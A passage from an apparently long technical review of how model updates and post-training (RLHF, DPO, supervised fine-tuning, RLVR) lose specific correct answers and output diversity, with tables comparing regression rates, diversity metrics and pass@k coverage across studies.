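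| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Items improved | Items worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The last two columns don't add up to the change in accuracy because they leave out small changes and count all large ones equally. When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled which answers belonged to which model, their procedure found essentially no changed items, so luck in sampling the answers doesn't explain the table. The table could still include changes that any retraining would have caused, but measuring those would require a second, separately trained copy of each model. The percentages are higher than they would be on many other tests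 because Xu and Wu avoided tests on which the models nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench, but only 0.04 points lower if the scoring tolerates small differences in format. A person reading the replies might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

Losses can also cluster by subject. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked smaller open models 2,000 questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3, doing reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in law, economics and psychology but got worse at physics. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but got worse at law.

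Asking each question once would have recorded these changes poorly. When Cacioli compared single answers from the two Llama models, 329 questions flipped, but 83 of those showed no reliable change over ten attempts. The single-answer comparison also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes.

Cacioli reports that Qwen's 254 losses did not exceed a chance baseline of 299. That baseline appears to come from picking questions at random and swapping the two models' complete sets of answers to them. Swapping preserves the size of every change and randomizes only its direction, so about half of the 560 changed questions would count as losses every time. The result shows that losses didn't outnumber gains, but it doesn't show that the losses were noise.

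Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that the old model's low confidence explains only some of the correct answers lost in an update, and fewer of them on harder tasks. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen 2.5 correctly answered the blue whale, but Qwen 3 answered the howler monkey. None of the warning signs Sheng and Lu tested worked best for every task and update.

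The size of the loss can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether search results are relevant. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash gave a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

### Adding abstention without losing answers

Training a model to abstain when it can't answer may make it miss questions it used to get right. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, measured this loss in a 3-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. Some of the questions have no valid answer, and for those the model should choose "none of the above".

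Zhang first trained the model on answerable questions. Its accuracy on 5,626 such questions rose from 86.72% to 87.22%, as it gained 57 correct answers and lost 29. The share of unanswerable questions on which it correctly abstained fell from 56.43% to 54.63%. He then tried several ways to improve abstention, all starting from this trained model.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct abstention | Answers lost | Answers gained | Kept of the 57 earlier gains |
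|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.22% | 54.63% | – | – | 57 |
| EmbLoRA | 86.85% | 64.65% | 62 | 41 | 40 |
| Plain abstention training | 85.32% | 87.47% | 140 | 33 | 23 |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 87.22% | 61.94% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed | 87.08% | 74.05% | 8 | 0 | 55 |

EmbLoRA, an existing method that continues training with an added signal about how well image and text match, lowered accuracy by only 0.37 points. But the model lost 62 correct answers, including 17 of the 57 it had just learned.

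Zhang's own method, ReFrain, leaves the model unchanged and works in three steps:

1. Train a simple classifier on the model's internal scores for its first output token, to estimate whether a question is answerable.
2. On a separate set of questions, find the highest threshold at which the number of lost correct answers stays within a chosen limit.
3. Replace the model's answer with "none of the above" whenever the estimate falls below the threshold.

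The result depends on the limit in the second step. With the classifier's default threshold, the same system abstained correctly 92.16% of the time but lost 298 correct answers.

In a further test on 912 answerable questions about science diagrams, EmbLoRA raised accuracy from 91.67% to 92.32% but lost seven correct answers, while both versions of ReFrain lost none. That loss is small and comes from a single training run. ReFrain can't correct wrong answers on answerable questions, whereas EmbLoRA corrected 13 here. Plain abstention training lost four correct answers and abstained correctly more often than either version of ReFrain (70.96%, against 41.79% and 66.05%), so a user who cares most about abstention might reasonably prefer it.

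## Preference-trained language models: what average diversity showed, 2022–2026

Requests for stories, advice or opinions have no answer key, so researchers can't list which correct answers a new model has lost. Most who studied such requests sampled several replies to each prompt, measured how much the replies differed, and averaged the result over many prompts. The average usually fell after post-training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* calls this decline "a well-known anecdotal observation", but it is much less clear which replies disappeared.

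### The first reports

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, davinci's replies varied widely. text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer, and it often gave single tokens a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97.

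Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that evens out next-token probabilities, made little difference at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. The newer model's ranking of the numbers also seemed unrelated to the base model's. Training had therefore changed both which numbers came up and how evenly, and an entropy score would have recorded only the second change.

janus blamed RLHF at first, but later added a correction: OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It also reports that collapse was stronger in this model than in RLHF models, some of which had higher entropy than base models.

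Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three methods more systematically: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies; RLHF; and best-of-N, which generates several replies and keeps the one that a reward model rates highest. They measured the diversity of each method's outputs and how well the model handled inputs unlike its training data. RLHF reduced diversity both among replies to the same input and across replies to different inputs. The researchers concluded that current methods trade diversity against generalization.

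Per-input diversity compares several replies to the same prompt and averages the result over prompts. Across-input diversity compares replies to different prompts, using one reply for each. A model that always gives the same recipe for a given dish, but different recipes for different dishes, scores low on per-input diversity and high on across-input diversity.

Per-input diversity and across-input entropy can both miss the loss of a rare behavior. Suppose a model always admits ignorance on the same 3% of questions and always answers the rest directly. Its per-input diversity, measured over behaviors, is zero. If further training makes it answer those 3% directly too, per-input diversity is still zero. Across-input entropy falls if nothing else changes, but not if the model also starts asking for clarification on many other questions, as the new model in the worked example did.

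### How a small preference becomes a near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace much of the decline to the formula that RLHF optimizes. RLHF has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer.
2. A reward model learns a score r for each reply, such that people prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).
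3. The language model π learns to maximize E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets the penalty for diverging from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is constant and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

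Dividing by β, which according to Slocum and colleagues usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, amplifies small differences in reward. A reward gap of 0.5 means that people prefer one reply to the other in 62% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the model giving the preferred reply rather than the other by e⁵, or about 148.

Suppose the company in the worked example starts with a model that matches the reference set, giving 90% direct answers (A), 6% requests for clarification (B) and 4% admissions of ignorance (C). Raters prefer A to C in 62% of comparisons and B to A in 53%, which is a reward gap of 0.13. The second row of this table shows the optimum for β = 0.1.

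| | A | B | C | Entropy over behaviors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0.57 |
| Standard training | 80% | 20% | 0.02% | 0.72 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | 66% | 33% | 1.1% | 1.00 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 43% | 38% | 19% | 1.51 |

Standard training raises the entropy but reduces how often the model admits ignorance, from once in 25 replies to about once in 4,200. A sample of 1,000 replies would probably contain no such admission. Nearly four in ten raters had preferred the admission to a direct answer.

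Slocum and colleagues state that if a share p of people prefer one of two replies, that reply's probability at the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model. If people split 80–20, β = 0.1 and the starting model gives both replies equally often, the majority's choice appears 99.9999% of the time.

They also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If pairwise preferences follow these proportions and the starting model is neutral, the trained model would choose a universal basic income in about two replies per million, by the same arithmetic.

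These figures describe the end point of perfect training, which real training may not reach. Favoring the majority can also be useful when raters disagree because of random error, since it removes noise. In one widely used preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. But the formula does not distinguish raters' mistakes from sincere minority opinions.

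The proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two terms. One rewards entropy, with weight α, and the other keeps the model close to its earlier copy, with weight β. Standard training sets α equal to β. At α = 1, replies match people's preferences, apart from the starting model's influence. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more of the hardest grade-school math problems than a DPO model when both had 128 attempts. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

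The last two rows of the table show what the remedy would do in the example, with β still 0.1. It brings back admissions of ignorance, but at α = 1 they are nearly five times as common as in the starting model. Because a single setting evens out all the replies, insults would also return if C stood for them.

A weak or badly designed KL penalty may not be the only cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing average reward is enough to make equally good outcomes drift apart. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i and a_i its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Under idealized training,

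d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and each earn a reward of 1, while a wrong answer has a probability of 0.2 and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Each answer's expected update is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so the gap between them widens even though they earn the same reward.

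Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. But the push weakens as the wrong answer becomes rarer, and if every possible outcome earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and nothing would change. So the equation gives the direction of the drift but doesn't establish that a real model will collapse completely.

Their fix divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the current batch of samples. On a grid with four equally good targets, ordinary training concentrated on one, while the corrected version reached all four. To apply this to text, a developer has to decide which replies count as the same outcome, which is much like listing the behaviors.

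### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The most detailed record of these losses comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, who wrote *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The developers of Olmo 3 had released copies of the 7-billion-parameter model from every stage of training. This let the researchers follow three routes from the same base model:

- Think went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then DPO, then RLVR.
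- Instruct started from the first Think stage. It went through more supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then its own DPO and RLVR.
- RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. It has six versions, which differ mainly in what the training rewarded.

For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 replies, removed any reasoning that came before the final answer, and applied four metrics:

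- Lexical diversity counts the distinct runs of one to five tokens and divides by the number expected from random draws.
- Semantic diversity converts each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and takes the average cosine distance between pairs.
- Logical diversity uses a classifier to judge whether one reply implies or contradicts another. A value of 0 means that the replies imply each other, 1 is neutral, and anything above 1 means that contradictions predominate.
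- The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of different replies. It uses the same vectors as semantic diversity, so agreement between these two metrics is not independent evidence.

All four measure per-input diversity. The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. This table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

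| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On both of the longer routes, the biggest loss of diversity came before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think lost so much in the first stage because its examples came from only two models. Instruct's broader examples restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but DPO then removed much of the diversity that remained. Instruct began as a copy of a model that had already lost diversity, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the examples from the effect of retraining.

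Average diversity rose slightly during Think's reinforcement learning stage, even though that stage had no KL penalty, which should have made the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe easier to see. Instruct, which went through the same kind of training, lost a little diversity on average, but it lost 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The drift may be real, but it was small on most tasks.

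RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but also many of its faults. Its versions got 50–61% of the GSM8K problems right on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

### More words, fewer stories

The metrics disagreed most on creative writing. These are the scores for 500 story prompts on the Think route.

| Metric | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
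|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Logical diversity | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Vendi Score | 6.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Lexical diversity more than tripled, semantic diversity fell by nearly two-thirds, and logical diversity hardly changed. A developer who tracked only lexical diversity would have seen a large gain and missed the semantic loss. The stories did improve on one measure, as a language model judge preferred them to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

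The lexical score can rise because it counts phrases regardless of their subject. Sixteen stories with the same plot will score well if each is worded differently. If a base model keeps repeating a sentence, it will score badly even when its 16 stories have nothing else in common. Such repetition probably explains part of the base model's low score, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6. At 1.0, with slightly different sampling settings, the base model's lexical diversity was 0.36 and its semantic diversity 0.59, so the two metrics would still have moved in opposite directions.

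Stories are an extreme case of a common pattern. Between the base model and the final Think model, lexical diversity rose on 10 of the 15 tasks, while semantic diversity fell on all 15. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, lexical diversity rose from 0.24 to 0.74 and semantic diversity fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

On PRISM, the logical score for Think stayed just above 1, so its replies still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. This could mean the model still expressed opposing views, or only that it was inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues write that their metrics "cannot determine which perspectives are lost". They add that a model could score well on such metrics after losing whole viewpoints, or score badly while keeping the most important ones.

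Their results include one countable loss, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. The base model gave at least one correct reply in 16 attempts on 28.5% of the questions, and the final Think model did so on 19.3%, a net loss of about 75 questions. First-try accuracy fell much less, from 10.0% to 8.6%, and lexical diversity rose from 0.46 to 0.61. This is close to the strongest kind of evidence that diversity scores can hide losses, since one rose while correct answers disappeared. But semantic diversity fell sharply on the same task, which would have been a warning, and the paper doesn't list the questions lost and gained.

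The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering made the final answers alike. They forced the Think models to answer immediately and reported that diversity did not recover on any task. But in their own table, semantic diversity on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, with the share judged better than a reference summary falling from 38% to 13%, so some of the recovered variety was probably error. The claim holds for most other tasks.

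### The case for less variety

Much of the variation that post-training removes is undesirable. Base models ramble, drift off the subject and make mistakes, and a diversity score can count all of this as variety. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from quality control and from combining information. For example, if someone asks four times why the Roman Empire fell, a base model might name a different cause each time, while an assistant might explain all four causes in every reply. The assistant's replies would be nearly identical, but each would tell the reader more than any one of the base model's.

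A similar argument applies to uncertainty. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability, replying "probably" every time is more helpful than replying "yes" to four people and "no" to the fifth.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, account for quality when measuring diversity and find that preference-tuned models can then be more diverse than base models. Suppose a base model produces 16 different programs, of which four work, while a tuned model produces 16 working programs of six different kinds. The tuned model repeats itself more, but it produces six distinct working programs compared with the base model's four.

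Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality-control argument on six tasks where a program can check the output. They measured semantic diversity over all 16 outputs and again over only the correct ones. If post-training removed only errors, diversity among the correct outputs would not fall. The table shows how much of the total decline remained when they counted only correct outputs.

| Task | Share of the decline that remained |
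|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 83% |
| Three sets of math problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The quality-control argument explains most of the decline on HumanEval and little of it on IFEval. The results on the two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, are less certain than they look. On HumanEval, the base model produced a correct program for only 14% of the 164 problems, so the comparison covers at most 23 of them. On MBPP, the averages in the paper's table imply that 62–65% of the decline remained after controlling for quality, not 38%. A separate measure of program structure also fell among correct MBPP programs, from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think.

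These results don't refute Shypula and colleagues, because the two papers measure different things. The average distance between correct outputs doesn't reflect how many there are. Think solved 96% of the HumanEval problems at least once in 16 tries, so it will have a large advantage on a measure that credits valid outputs. It is also the better choice for a programmer who needs one working solution.

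But neither argument shows that a particular behavior has survived. The tuned model can write six kinds of working program, but it may lack one of the four that the base model could write, such as the only one that runs in limited memory. Counting only valid outputs removes errors from the score, but the score still doesn't measure which valid outputs remain. Setting a high standard for validity doesn't help either, because all three behaviors in the company's example are valid.

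Whether an assistant's replies combine the information in the base model's answers is easier to check item by item. An evaluator can list the causes that the base model gave for the fall of Rome and look for each one in the assistant's replies. If a minority explanation is missing from all of them, the evaluator can see that it was lost, however much other information each reply contains. But some behaviors can't be combined in one reply. A story has one ending, a request for a random number calls for one number, and a reply can't both answer a question confidently and admit that the model doesn't know.

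### Which replies changed

A few studies come closer to tracking particular replies. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) studied how models associate words with colors and found less conceptual diversity after alignment. Their measure is more specific than the distance between whole replies, but it doesn't identify which associations were lost, because losing different ones can narrow the range in the same way.

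*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability models gave to people's actual responses in psychology experiments, using transcripts from 208,021 participants with nearly 26 million responses. Post-trained models almost always predicted these responses less well than the base models they came from. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew over successive generations of Qwen models.

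Binz and colleagues found that the models' most likely response matched people's choices less often after post-training. Greater certainty alone would have left the most likely response the same, so post-training had changed which response came first, as janus had noticed with the random numbers. Some of the lost responses were presumably human mistakes, which a tutor should avoid but a psychologist wants a simulated participant to reproduce. The change can be partly reversed. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even in experiments it had not seen.

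*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested whether post-training causes the convergence at all. The researchers gave 100 open-ended prompts to four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families and sampled 50 replies to each prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, the replies to most prompts were already very similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.7. DPO and RLVR increased the similarity only modestly, and nearly the same prompts had the most uniform replies at each stage.

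They then counted individual metaphors. First they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. Even so, the resulting model had a clear favorite for four of the topics. Next they added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again:

- If the added metaphor used the model's existing favorite image, that image then appeared in 48–92% of the outputs.
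- If it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%.
- If it used a food the model had never mentioned, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't pick it up. For time, the researchers had to repeat the example five to seven times before it did.

The base models also produced some metaphors far more often than others. With a plain prompt, Llama's metaphors for time varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 most often compared time to a thief, at 85% and 76%. Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn these preferences in pretraining and that later training reveals and amplifies them.

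The experiments support this conclusion for metaphors, but they cover only five topics, and all the fine-tuning used one small base model. The repeated food example also shows that fine-tuning can introduce a new favorite if the training data contains enough copies of it, and commercial training sets are far larger. Post-training can still do harm even if the original favorite came from an earlier stage. A user of the base model could still get the rubber band from a plain prompt, but whether a user of the assistant could get it by asking is a separate question.

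The most common metaphor can also change while the model stays just as repetitive. The table compares the Llama base model, given the assistant-style prompt, with the version trained on the food metaphors.

| Topic | Base model's favorite | Favorite after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | river (48%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (20%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | map (34%) |
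| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | photograph (46%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | window (13%) |

Three of the five favorites changed. The different prompts may explain some of this, since Fortier and colleagues found that showing the base model metaphors about nature moved it toward images such as mist and seeds. The old favorites may also still appear, but less often. For nostalgia, though, a repetitiveness score would show only that the favorite's share rose from 30% to 46%, not that the photograph had replaced the time machine.

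## Reasoning models: problems gained and problems lost, 2025–2026

Programs can check reasoning models' answers, so researchers can list which problems a model became able or unable to solve after training, much as they did with compressed classifiers. But they usually let the model try each problem many times, so the relevant behavior is solving a given problem at least once in a stated number of attempts. A negative flip, by contrast, compares one answer before an update with one after it.

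### One attempt or thousands

The formula for seeing a rare behavior in a sample also gives the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts, if the model solves the problem with probability p each time:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Nobody knows p, so an evaluator samples n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives the standard estimator, which avoids this bias:

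1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimator is the share of all sets of k attempts from the n that contain at least one correct attempt. If one of 256 attempts was correct, the estimate of pass@64 is 64/256, or 25%, while the simple formula gives 22%. When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

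This is why researchers read pass@k at large k as coverage. A problem the model solves 2% of the time counts as 0.02 in pass@1 but 0.994 in pass@256. So pass@256 is close to the share of problems the model can solve at all, with every problem weighted equally.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the starting model solves one half the time and the other 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this pattern to RLVR pushing the success rate on some problems toward 100% and lowering it on others.

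### The dispute over what RLVR adds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR models beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. According to Zhou, the pattern appeared across training algorithms, model families and task types. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already reach, but does not extend the range of problems it can solve.

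ProRL, published the same year, argued the opposite. Its model was trained for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty whose reference copy was periodically reset so that the model would keep exploring. The paper reported that RLVR can substantially expand what a model can solve, and that the narrowing appears mainly in domains where the base model was already well trained.

Some of the disagreement comes from how programs read answers. The ProRL model was trained on tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers, so it had learned the expected answer formats. When Wu and colleagues tested its starting model on the same puzzles, many answers were in the wrong format. For example, when asked to factor 561, the starting model might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker accepted only "3 × 11 × 17". Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the answer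 extraction more lenient. Without such changes, a model's score can rise because it has learned the format, even if it is no better at solving the puzzles.

### How rewarding right answers can lose some

A model can lose solutions by training on correct answers. This would not happen if training adjusted each problem separately and multiplied the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Wu and colleagues prove that the success rate could then only rise, so pass@k could not fall for any k. But a real model uses the same parameters for every problem and learns from only a few attempts at each.

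Zhou traces the losses to problems that the model rarely solves. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are wrong, they have the same score and the problem contributes almost nothing to the update. For a problem with a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups. Updates from easier problems still change the shared parameters, and may make the rare solution even rarer before training samples it.

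In Zhou's remedy, the starting model tries each training problem eight times. If every attempt fails, a penalty for drifting from the starting model replaces the reward for that problem. Otherwise, training proceeds as usual. Over three training runs on olympiad problems, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO.

Liu (2026) gives a more general argument in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. Liu models RLVR as changing only how often a language model uses each of a fixed set of strategies. Suppose the model tries algebra 70% of the time and geometry 30%. Two problems can be solved only with algebra and a third only with geometry, and the right strategy always works. Accuracy is then 57%. If training raises the share of algebra to 99.9%, accuracy rises to 67%, but the chance of solving the geometry problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 23%.

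Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any change that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model overtakes the trained one at large k.

Liu concludes that RLVR "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but Liu's mathematical model assumes much of this conclusion. Each strategy has a fixed success rate on each problem, so training can change how often the language model uses geometry, but not how well it uses it. The tradeoff can also disappear if one strategy is good at everything. In one of Liu's examples, a generalist strategy nearly matches two specialists on their best problems and does much better on a third problem. Switching to it raises accuracy by 17 points without making any problem harder. The theorem therefore explains how losses can arise,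 but not how common they are.

### Counting problems instead of averaging them

Wu and colleagues counted them. They gave each RLVR model and its starting model the same questions, with up to 8,192 attempts at each, and sorted the questions into four groups: both models solved it (kept), only the RLVR model did (gained), only the starting model did (lost), or neither did (never solved). Two rates summarize the counts:

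retention = kept / (kept + lost)

discovery = gained / (kept + gained)

Discovery is the share of the RLVR model's solved questions that are new.

| RLVR model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved | Retention | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 93.6% | 1.5% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 98.0% | 1.0% |
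| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 96.9% | 1.0% |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 99.1% | 0.3% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 88.0% | 9.8% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a later version of the model, gained 48 and lost 175, or 3.6 losses for every gain. But every model could still solve most of the questions its starting model could, and the larger models could still solve nearly all of them.

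The discovery rates are low partly because the starting models had left relatively few questions unsolved. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 of the 841 questions that its starting model had failed (5.7%) and lost 175 of the 2,563 that it had solved (6.8%), so the two rates are much closer than the counts. AceReason-7B gained 4.4% of the unsolved questions and lost 2.0% of the solved ones. Coverage still fell in both cases, but the counts don't show that these models were worse at learning new problems than at keeping old ones.

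Coverage can also stay the same while the set of solved questions changes. On a set of 50 LiveBench questions that ask the model to correct typos, AceReason-7B lost two of its 12 solved questions and gained two others, so coverage stayed at 24.0%. On the same set, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost three and gained two, going from 13 solved questions to 12.

The RLVR models can do far better than their starting models on the first attempt even when they gain no coverage. On hard graph-coloring puzzles in Reasoning Gym, ProRL was right 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, although both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and its starting model scored 4%, but at 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

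If the starting model solves a question only once in 8,192 attempts, the correct answer may be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME, a US high-school math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Models don't guess at random, but the programs that check their work usually look only at the final answer. If a model stops making lucky guesses, its pass@8192 falls even though it has lost nothing useful. Wu and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that RLVR looks better when the reasoning must be correct as well as the answer.

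Wu and colleagues also measured the likelihood each model assigned to reasoning written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions ProRL had lost, it assigned this reasoning a lower likelihood than its starting model did in every comparison, which suggests that ProRL lost more than correct guesses. On questions it had gained, it assigned a higher one. But the likelihood also fell on questions that neither model solved, so the decline isn't specific to the losses.

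Supervised fine-tuning gave the opposite result, with more problems gained than lost. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same problems. With 256 attempts at each OlympiadBench question, the fine-tuned copy gained 49 questions and lost 25, while the DAPO copy gained 25 and lost 61. Zhou suggests this is likely because fine-tuning can bring in solutions from outside, whereas RLVR mostly reweights what the model itself samples.

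### Token entropy and answer entropy

ProRL's token entropy rose while its answer entropy fell by about half. For token entropy, Wu and colleagues computed the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position, then averaged it over all positions in 32 responses to each question. They computed answer entropy from the share of responses that ended in each final answer.

Token entropy can rise while answer entropy falls, because a model may vary its wording or steps more and still reach the same answer more often. In DAPO-32B, another RLVR model, token entropy also rose, from 0.18 to 0.29, while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. In the AceReason models and Skywork-OR1-7B, both entropies fell.

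Rising token entropy is therefore no evidence that a model reaches more answers. Falling answer entropy is also no evidence that the model has lost useful answers, because much of the entropy before training comes from wrong answers and unfinished responses. Most math problems have one right answer, so a perfect model would have an answer entropy of zero on them.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a question that has one right and one wrong answer. Suppose training multiplies the odds of the right answer by nine. A model that was right 10% of the time is now right 50% of the time, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. If it was already right 50% of the time, it is now right 90% of the time, and its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. The same improvement in odds can therefore raise or lower entropy. A model that gave the wrong answer 90% of the time would also have an entropy of 0.33.

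Answer entropy tracked the losses poorly in two models with the same starting point. It fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in AceReason-7B, which lost 9 math questions and gained 5. It fell slightly less in Skywork-OR1-7B, from 0.75 to 0.54, but that model lost 34 questions and gained 2.

### New solutions behind a falling score

A decline in pass@256 is also a net figure, so someone who sees only the decline may make the reverse error of concluding that RLVR taught the model nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* by following individual problems through training.

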